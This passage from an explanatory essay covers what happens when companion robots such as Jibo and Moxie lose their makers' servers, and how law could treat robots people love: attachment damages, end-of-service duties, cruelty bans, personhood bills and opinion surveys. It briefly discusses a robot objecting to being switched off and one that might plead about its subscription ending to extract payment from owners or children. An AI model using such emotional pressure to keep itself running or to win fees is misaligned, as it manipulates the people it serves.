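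A few robots have carried on without either company. Hackaday's *Long Live Jibo Our Adorable Robot Companion* (2019) describes an owner, Guilherme Martins, who set out to replace the computer inside his Jibo so that it would keep working after the servers shut down. The developers' software could no longer be downloaded by then, so he had to look for another way to control the robot. Before Jibo Inc. closed, MIT had obtained a licence to keep using the robot for education and research. In July 2026 the MIT Media Lab's *Jibo Community Social Robot Research Platform @Scale* (2026) workshop brought together people who had spent the previous weeks living with Jibos and developing for them. Sadowsky had hoped in 2019 that MIT might one day support ordinary owners too, but the workshop was about a research platform.

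### Moxie's 30 January deadline

Moxie, a robot that helped children practise social skills such as taking turns, cost about $800. Its maker, Embodied, announced in late 2024 that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn at the last minute. Embodied told parents in its *Closing FAQs* that Moxie would probably stop working within days and would not work offline. Repairs, warranties and the parents' app would end too.

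Embodied gave no refunds. It said that if the company or its assets were sold, it would try to prioritise people who had bought a Moxie in the previous 30 days. Parents paying in instalments had to contact their lenders, so some may have kept paying for a robot that no longer worked. Aftermath notes that Moxie had still been on sale. Embodied said its terms let it end the service without notice. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the closure to their children.

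The FAQ also said that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. Former members of the technical team then wrote OpenMoxie, a program that replicates much of those services and lets an owner run the robot from a home computer. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told families to install a final update and warned that the servers would close by 30 January. It offered no technical support and directed anyone with questions to a Reddit forum.

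OpenMoxie was much better than nothing for parents who could follow the instructions. Yang and colleagues call it damage control because it came at the last minute and many families lacked the skills to use it. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied the company's announcements and owners' online reactions, and also concluded that parents had to carry the emotional and technical burden.

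Yang and colleagues also asked 72 American adults who was responsible for the children's distress. Participants most often named the company, but some blamed parents, developers, marketers or the government. They were almost evenly divided over whether the service should have to continue. Opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. One participant thought it "insane" that a companion robot's software more or less simulated death, since its developers could have kept some basic functions working.

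Before answering, everyone watched four minutes of videos that the researchers had selected from social media, showing children struggling with the loss of Moxie. The survey therefore shows whom people blame after seeing upset children, but not how many of Moxie's owners were upset, since parents are unlikely to film a child who isn't.

### Paying to keep a companion

Owners may be willing to pay the most for a robot when they are about to lose it. WHYY's *Be wary of robot emotions; 'simulated love is never love'* describes Christal White, whose Jibo had begun to annoy her by interrupting conference calls. She and her husband were thinking of moving it to the guest bedroom, but when it announced that its servers would close, "my heart broke," she said.

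Nobody asked White for money, but Kate Darling and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog have both warned that companies could exploit people's attachment to robots, for instance by charging for an upgrade that an owner feels unable to refuse. The experiment with Nao suggests that this could work, since far more people left the robot on when it objected to being switched off. A robot that said it was scared of its subscription ending might get a similar response, although people in the experiment didn't have to pay to leave the robot on.

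There is little direct evidence on whether companies use people's attachment to robots to raise prices. Yang and colleagues cite research on the marketing of children's companion robots, which plays on parents' anxieties with phrases such as "always patient, always present" and avoids the word "robot". This marketing encourages attachment, but the research doesn't show that a company later used the attachment to raise its prices.

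Subscriptions may soon provide a test of these effects. In May 2026, Colin Angle, who used to run iRobot, introduced a furry four-legged companion robot called a Familiar. His company, Familiar Machines & Magic, advertises robots that "build and sustain human connection". Semafor's *iRobot founder faces Chinese market again* reports that he wants to lower the initial price and charge a subscription, which would earn the company more in the long run.

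Customers could say that connection is what they want to buy. People pay vets to treat elderly cats and don't usually think the vets are exploiting them. A subscription can also protect an owner, because servers cost money every month, and a company that charges only once has to keep finding new customers to cover the cost of serving the old ones.

This is a good reply if the owner knows the full price before she becomes attached. Suppose a companion costs €400 plus €20 a month. She can compare the five-year total of €1,600 with the alternatives. If the company doubles the fee after two years, the total rises to €2,320. She might have refused that price in the shop, but refusing it now would mean giving up a robot that greets her every morning. The company could avoid the problem by fixing the fee for the robot's expected life, or by keeping its basic functions working if she stops paying.

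The reply is weaker for children's robots, because the child forms the bond but a parent agrees to the price. Even if the parent understood the risk when buying Moxie, a six-year-old did not weigh the pleasure of having a friend against the chance of losing it. If the robot then asked the child to get a parent to renew, the company would be using the child's distress to collect its fee.

### What a seller can do when a service ends

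A seller with money can give refunds when it ends service, but a bankrupt one usually can't. When Amazon ended service for the business version of its Astro robot in 2024, it promised customers a refund of the $2,349.99 price and a $300 credit, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. With 10,000 robots in use at €800 each, full refunds would cost €8 million, which a company that is closing might not have.

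A buyer of the company's technology may be able to pay, but may arrange the deal to avoid paying. When Humane sold assets to HP in 2025, owners of its AI Pin, a wearable device, had ten days before almost all of the pin's features stopped working. Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* estimates that reimbursing the owners of even 8,000 pins would have cost $5.6 million.

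Giving notice before ending service is cheaper if the seller plans for it. Suppose a robot's servers cost €2 a month to run. The seller could guarantee a final year of service by setting aside €24 from each sale, out of reach of its other creditors. Parents would then have months to prepare a child, and engineers would have time to finish something like OpenMoxie and test it with people who don't write software.

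Owners should also be able to get their data back. Embodied promised to delete families' data when it dissolved, but said the data would go to any company that bought the business. It did not mention giving families a copy. A useful export would include what the robot had learned as well as photographs, in a format that replacement software could read. Otherwise a family might get Moxie working again and find that it had lost the child's name.

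Opening the software lets owners keep a robot running after everyone has left the company, but Sadowsky's worry about hackers applies especially to a robot with a camera in a child's bedroom. The safest version would work only on the home network, with the camera off until a parent turned it on. Embodied made no promises about OpenMoxie's security, so parents had to judge that risk themselves.

In *What Happens When Robots Die?*, Aaron argues for industry-wide end-of-life standards. Until companies adopt them, parents can ask a shop assistant to disconnect a robot from the internet and see what it can still do.

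## How the law could treat robots that people care about

In 2015 a man in Japan kicked a shop's Pepper robot because an employee had annoyed him, and the police arrested him. Giger, Piçarra and colleagues note in *Humanization of robots* that he faced a charge of damaging property, not of assaulting the robot. He could have faced the same charge for damaging any other equipment in the shop, because in law he had wronged only the robot's owner.

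This seems a fair result for the shop, but property law does little in two other situations. If the man had bought a Pepper and kicked it every evening, he would normally have broken no law, even if watching upset his children. And if somebody destroys a robot that its owner loves, the owner can usually claim only its market value.

People who love a robot but don't own it are in an even weaker position. If a vandal had wrecked Pip while it was working, the care home could have claimed its value, but Mrs Hale, who said good night to it, could have claimed nothing.

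Lawmakers who want to do more have several options, which the table lists from least to most.

| Legal rule | Replacing a robot | Sacrificing it to protect people | Scrapping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property law | The owner decides | Allowed, though a rescuer may have to pay for someone else's robot | The owner decides, within the rules on electronic waste |
| Damages for attachment | A person who breaks a loved robot may owe more than a similar one costs | A rescuer may owe more too, unless the law exempts her | A workshop that scraps the wrong robot pays more |
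| Rules on disposal and end of service | Owners can get parts and software for longer | No change | The maker must give notice and return the owner's data |
| Ban on cruelty | No change | Allowed, because there is a good reason for the harm | Allowed, but not by battering the robot for fun |
| Legal personhood | Depends on the rights: the robot might have to agree | The robot might be entitled to refuse | Could be anything from closing a company to killing |

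### Paying for attachment

Pets are the closest precedent for a loved robot because they too are property. Legal systems differ on what owners can recover when a pet is hurt or killed. In *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013), the Texas Supreme Court refused to compensate a family for the loss of their dog's companionship after a shelter worker mistakenly put the dog down. In Tennessee, an owner can claim up to $5,000 for that loss if someone unlawfully kills their dog or cat. German law lets an owner recover vet's bills even when they greatly exceed the animal's market value.

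The Texas court left in place an older rule that lets people recover the sentimental value of an heirloom. If someone destroys a Texan's robot, the owner might therefore have a stronger case by comparing it to an heirloom than to a dog. But the rule is meant for things whose value is mainly sentimental, and many used robots have a market price.

The argument for compensating owners above the market price is that this price leaves out most of what an attached owner loses. A repair shop that risks paying only €100 for an old robot has little reason to label it carefully, even though the owner may want that particular robot back.

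However, people can easily claim to grieve for a robot, and it is hard to check whether they do. A courier also can't know whether a box contains a spare vacuum cleaner or a robot that a family has named and would mourn. He would have to insure against the worst case and charge every customer for it, including those who feel nothing for their robots. Manufacturers could increase what other people owe for breaking their robots by making the robots more lovable.

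The German approach avoids much of this difficulty. A court could make whoever broke a robot pay a reasonable repair bill, even one higher than the robot's value, but only if the owner had the repair done. An owner who didn't care about that particular robot would usually prefer the cash. Choosing the repair is therefore better evidence of an owner's attachment than her own description of it, and the court doesn't have to put a price on her feelings. The rule can't help if the robot is beyond repair, but a legislature could add a modest fixed sum for those cases, as Tennessee does for pets.

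Any such rule needs an exception for emergencies, so that the passer-by who smashes HK-12 to reach Ben does not have to worry about how much Aya's children loved it.

### Duties for the maker

Damages help when somebody breaks a robot, but not when the robot stops working because its maker has failed, as happened with Jibo and Moxie. A legislature could require makers to give notice before they end a service, let owners take their data, and keep selling parts for a fixed number of years.

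These rules don't depend on a theory about what robots feel. They would help both owners who are attached to their robots and owners who just want the floor cleaned, which makes them easier to defend than anything further down the table. One precedent is in the EU, where countries had until 31 July 2026 to introduce rules requiring the makers of certain appliances, such as washing machines, to offer repairs at a reasonable price after the guarantee has run out. Household robots like HK-12 aren't among those appliances.

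A large company can afford to store neck motors for ten years, but a start-up with 6,000 customers may not be able to, and might never launch its robot if the law required this. A bankrupt company is also unlikely to meet the duty unless the law has made it set money aside from each sale.

Existing EU rules on old electronics deal with the metals and poisons in them rather than with people's attachment to robots. They make producers pay for collection and recycling, and the better this works, the sooner a robot is dismantled. Lawmakers who wanted to help owners say goodbye could let them keep a part or give them a few weeks to change their minds. There seems to be little reason to go further and forbid owners to scrap robots they no longer want.

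### A ban on cruelty

Darling suggests giving robots limited protection modelled on animal abuse laws, which would apply to the man who kicks his own Pepper robot. Legislators could forbid cruelty to robots, as they do with animals, without changing who owns them or making them legal persons.

A ban on violence against robots would need a justification that doesn't depend on robots' suffering or on the unproven link between cruelty to robots and cruelty to people. In *Should Violence Against Robots Be Banned?* (2022), Mamak proposes banning such violence only in public, where he argues it offends public morality. Many places already ban public nudity and swearing, and legislators there didn't have to show that either would harm anyone's body or property.

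This proposal is narrower than it sounds. It would cover the incident at the shop in Japan, where the police could already bring a charge, but not a man who kicks his own Pepper at home. It would also need exceptions for engineers who knock walking robots over to test their balance, film crews who blow robots up, and recyclers whose yards may be visible from the road.

In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to the whole discussion. They argue that robots are tools through which people act on one another, and so could not have rights. They also argue that worrying about robots draws attention away from people whom machines already harm, such as badly paid workers who label training data for AI systems and people who suffer from biased decisions.

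A small public-order offence wouldn't take up much of lawmakers' time, but protecting robots sometimes conflicts directly with people's interests. In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco hired a security robot to patrol the pavements around its building, where homeless people had been camping. People knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. They could already be charged with damaging property. A cruelty law might have added a second offence, giving the robot extra protection against the people it was there to move along. This conflict is the best reason to keep such a law narrow, or to do without it until somebody shows that it would protect people.

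### Making a robot a legal person

Legal personhood has little to do with moral standing. A company is a legal person because it is useful for companies to own property, sign contracts and be liable for debts. Its shareholders can close it down without wronging it. If a robot had only the same legal status as a company, its owner might be able to shut it down permanently by filing a form.

Several governments have given robots honours that resemble personhood. Harris and Anthis mention that Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen in 2017, and that the Japanese town of Nanto entered the robot seal Paro in a household register in 2010. These honours look more like publicity than law, since nobody seems to have enforced any resulting right on either robot's behalf.

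The serious argument for personhood is about accountability. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein think it could be useful for advanced AI systems to own property and make contracts. If such a system harmed someone and no human was at fault, the victim might have nobody to sue. If the system had its own goals and needed money or computing power to reach them, the threat of losing those resources as a penalty might give it a reason to obey the law. The system wouldn't have to be conscious for this to work, just as companies respond to fines without being conscious.

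Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant give the main reply in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They warn that people would use robots with legal personhood to escape their own liability, and that victims might have no effective way to make such a robot pay. Suppose a delivery firm turned each of its robots into a legal person with €2,000 in its account. If one knocked down a cyclist and caused €80,000 of harm, the cyclist could sue the robot and win but would collect only €2,000, while the firm kept its delivery profits.

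A legislature could make the firm insure each robot for a million euros. That would solve the cyclist's problem, but it would work just as well if the robot were property, as compulsory insurance does for cars. So for robots in people's homes, personhood adds little except a way to avoid paying. The question is harder to settle for the autonomous systems that Salib and Goldstein have in mind, and AI Frontiers concedes that much more work is needed to find out whether legal incentives would influence them.

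If the law gave robots personhood with full human rights, scrapping one would be something like homicide, and a company that could copy its robots could also create new voters. Hardly anyone proposes this for existing robots.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider new rules on robots. Parliament suggested creating a legal status "in the long run" so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons". The purpose was to make such robots responsible for damage they caused, though people often cite the proposal as a step towards robot rights. It would not have protected a robot from mistreatment by its owner. The resolution was only a request and gave no robot any status.

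In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics from 14 European countries objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought science fiction and sensational press reports had led the European Parliament to overestimate what even the most advanced robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personhood suited robots. A robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and the status of a company wouldn't work because a company always has human beings behind it.

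The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group it had set up concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality. The Parliament changed its own position in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on AI liability stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

Since then the EU has focused on the people and companies behind the machines. A product liability directive adopted in 2024 treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for defects. The directive will apply to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

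### American laws against personhood

Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho was first, although its legislators mainly had rivers and animals in mind. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", but doesn't change the status of existing companies. LegiScan's *ID H0720* (2022) records that it passed the House 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and took effect on 1 July 2022. North Dakota banned legal personhood for AI in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023).

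Since May 2024, Utah's *Legal personhood restricted* (Utah Legislature, 2024) has barred any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood in eleven categories, including AI, inanimate objects, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The ban covers the courts (Counsel Stack, 2026), which might otherwise recognise a new kind of person, because American judges can develop the law through their decisions. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged the law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

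In April 2026, Tennessee became the fourth state to pass a law denying AI legal personhood. The law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's summary, *HB 849* (2025). AI Frontiers counted such bills in twelve states by September 2026, but only those four states had passed them into law.

Oklahoma came close to banning personhood for AI. Its House of Representatives passed the bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), the bill received a favourable "do pass" report in April. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Public Radio Tulsa that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He worried that a company might blame a car crash on the AI that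 was driving.

Several bills also address whether AI has a mind. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law and bar them from marrying. A bill in Ohio would do much the same. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wanted to stop AI from acquiring a spouse's powers, such as making medical decisions, and didn't expect people to hold weddings with robots, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, he answered that human beings bear God's image, The Regulatory Review reports.

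The bills often share wording. The Washington, South Carolina and Missouri bills all copied Utah's definitions and its eleven categories. Washington's sponsor was reacting to voters in the city of Everett who had given a river legal rights. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a study of the bills, reports virtually no organised opposition and little input from experts on AI or consciousness.

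A ban on personhood doesn't fully address the reasonable concern about blame that Maynard shares with Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. AI isn't a legal person anywhere in the United States, so a company that tries to blame its software is arguing that no human was at fault, and it could still argue that after a ban. Since 1 January 2026, California law has addressed that argument directly by barring a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law, which The National Law Review describes in *U.S. AI Law* (2026), doesn't mention personhood.

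Declaring that AI systems are not sentient is harder to defend, because a legislature can't decide whether something feels pain the way it decides who may own a house. The declaration is probably true of today's household robots, but it would remain law even if a later machine made it false. The Regulatory Review objects that none of these measures expires or provides for a review, and suggests a ten-year limit. Its claim that they settle the question permanently is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. But without a time limit, nobody has to reconsider the question unless a politician chooses to raise it.

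These laws would affect robot owners less than the headlines suggest. A robot denied personhood remains property, and the law could still compensate owners for their attachment to a robot or impose duties on its maker. A ban on personhood wouldn't clearly prevent a ban on cruelty either. Idaho and Utah deny personhood to animals in the same sentence as AI, yet both states punish cruelty to animals. A declaration like Missouri's would hinder legislators only if they wanted to protect robots because robots might suffer. They could still protect robots for the sake of the public.

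### What the public would support

Surveys mostly cover machines that don't exist yet. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues questioned 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The typical member of the public put the chance that any AI system could already feel or perceive at 5 per cent, and the typical researcher put it at 1 per cent. For such a system existing by 2034, their estimates were 30 and 25 per cent respectively.

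The respondents then imagined an AI system they were confident did have experiences. Both groups leaned towards giving it some protection, for instance by law or through the kind of care people give pets. They were much less willing to let it vote or become a citizen. They agreed most strongly that it should have responsibilities, such as answering for its actions. Support for protecting its welfare was far below support for protecting animals, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

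The questions about what Dreksler and colleagues call computing rights, which include updates, maintenance and access to energy, bear on replacement and scrapping. Even when they assumed that an AI system could feel, only 49 per cent of the public and 35 per cent of the researchers agreed that it should have these rights. A maker that stopped updating an ordinary robot could therefore expect fewer objections on the robot's behalf, though not fewer on its owner's behalf.

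The public's median answer was that they would need to be 67 per cent confident that an AI system had experiences before giving it some moral consideration, and the researchers' median was 65 per cent. Both figures are short of certainty, but far above the chance either group gave that any system had experiences in 2024. They are also high for a precaution, since people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is much lower, but a mistake about moral consideration could have much more serious consequences than carrying an umbrella unnecessarily.

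Other surveys found the same order of preferences but different levels of support. Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked 1,270 people online in 2020 about eleven rights that future robots and AI systems might have. Respondents opposed most of these rights but supported a right against cruel treatment. They also became more favourable after learning that some non-human entities already hold rights, which suggests that many hadn't thought about the question before. In the 2023 wave of the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 38 per cent of American adults supported legal rights for sentient AI.

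Answers about bans are less stable. In the same AIMS wave, 69 per cent wanted to ban sentient AI. A year later, only 31 per cent of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 per cent disagreed. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the wording or the answer options probably explain much of the difference. Politicians on either side could cite one of these surveys as evidence of public support.

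### Rules for a spider and a humanoid

People may answer differently when they have just watched somebody hurt a robot. In the study of robot abuse videos, 201 people saw a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot treated roughly, and were also asked whether society should make rules to protect robots. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* that people who had watched a man break the spider's legs off one by one mostly discussed the robot as somebody's belongings. "Robots already have protection", one wrote. "It's called 'property law'."

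Participants who had watched people kick the two-legged robot were more likely to say that companies, governments and individuals shared responsibility for how people treat robots. Some thought special laws might become necessary later. Participants disagreed most about the humanoid. One said that a toaster that looked human was still a toaster, while some wanted the robot to be protected as animals are, and one thought it should be able to defend itself.

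*Whether We Care, How We Reason*, a second analysis by Yang and colleagues, almost certainly uses the same data as the first, so lawmakers should count the two papers as one study. Both report 201 participants with an average age of 43.60, 107 of them men and 93 women, and an identical statistical result for how human the robots looked.

In the second paper, about 40 per cent of the 68 more traditionally minded participants who saw one of the two lifelike robots supported some form of legal protection, and about 60 per cent opposed it. Supporters appealed to social order, and several opponents pointed out that the robots were expensive property. More progressive participants who saw the same robots tended to say that protection should wait until robots could feel or had become part of the family. Hardly anyone in either group wanted to protect the spider for its own sake, although some viewers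 in the first paper favoured rules because they feared that cruelty to it would spread to living things.

There are reasons not to base a law on these answers. The videos showed different treatment as well as different robots, so the kicking and taunting may have seemed more like bullying than the dismantling, whatever the robot looked like. Some people who watched the spider video thought it showed a test. The first paper also calls the third robot humanoid when describing the method, but four-legged and animal-like when discussing the answers. The second paper identifies it as a Unitree G1, which walks on two legs. If that is right, an animal-like appearance can't explain why viewers demanded animal-style protection for it.

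Yang, Li and colleagues nevertheless recommend different rules for different robots, with property law for machines like the spider and broader protection for humanlike ones. This would follow public feeling, but it would also let manufacturers choose their robots' legal protection by choosing a body. For example, a company could make pushing over its security robot a more serious offence by giving the robot legs and a face. A robot that could suffer, however, would need protection even if it looked like a spider.

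### A damages claim for a robot worth €500

Suppose Tomas bought a companion robot for €3,000 six years ago. He is very fond of it, but it would now sell for only €500. A guest loses his temper and kicks it down the stairs. A technician can repair it for €1,200, and the broken robot has no scrap value.

In a hypothetical case, the law on attachment allows up to €1,000 for the loss of a loved robot, and the fine for cruelty is €800.

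| Rule | What the guest pays Tomas | What else follows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary property law | €500 | Tomas must add €700 if he wants the robot mended |
| Reasonable repairs, even above market value | €1,200 | He must have the repair done |
| Market value plus damages for attachment | €1,500 | He can pay for the repair and keep €300 |
| Rules on disposal and end of service | €500 | The maker still has to sell him the parts |
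| Ban on cruelty | €500 | The guest also pays the state €800 |
| Legal personhood | Possibly nothing | The robot claims €1,200 for its own repair |

Tomas doesn't get €3,000 under any rule, because he has already had six years' use of the robot. Ordinary property law gives him what he could have sold it for that morning, although he would have refused to sell it.

The attachment rule pays Tomas the most, but the full €1,000 is meant for someone who has lost his robot, and Tomas can get his back. If the court therefore reduced the sum for robots that could be repaired, he would have a reason to say that his couldn't be. Under the repair rule he gets €300 less but ends up with the robot, which is what he says he wants. The guest may complain that he is paying €1,200 for something worth €500. A court could answer that the guest kicked the robot, and it could limit the amount owed for accidents.

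The last row is uncertain because it depends on what kind of legal person the robot has become. If the robot is like a company that Tomas owns, the claim belongs to the robot and not to Tomas, just as shareholders usually can't sue when somebody damages their company's van. Someone, probably Tomas, would have to bring the claim on the robot's behalf.

If Tomas had kicked the robot down the stairs himself, he would owe nothing under the first four rules. Under the ban on cruelty, he might have to pay the €800 fine if the ban applied inside his home. Mamak's ban would not apply there. If the robot were a legal person with a right not to be damaged, he could owe it €1,200, and might have to pay the money into an account he controlled.
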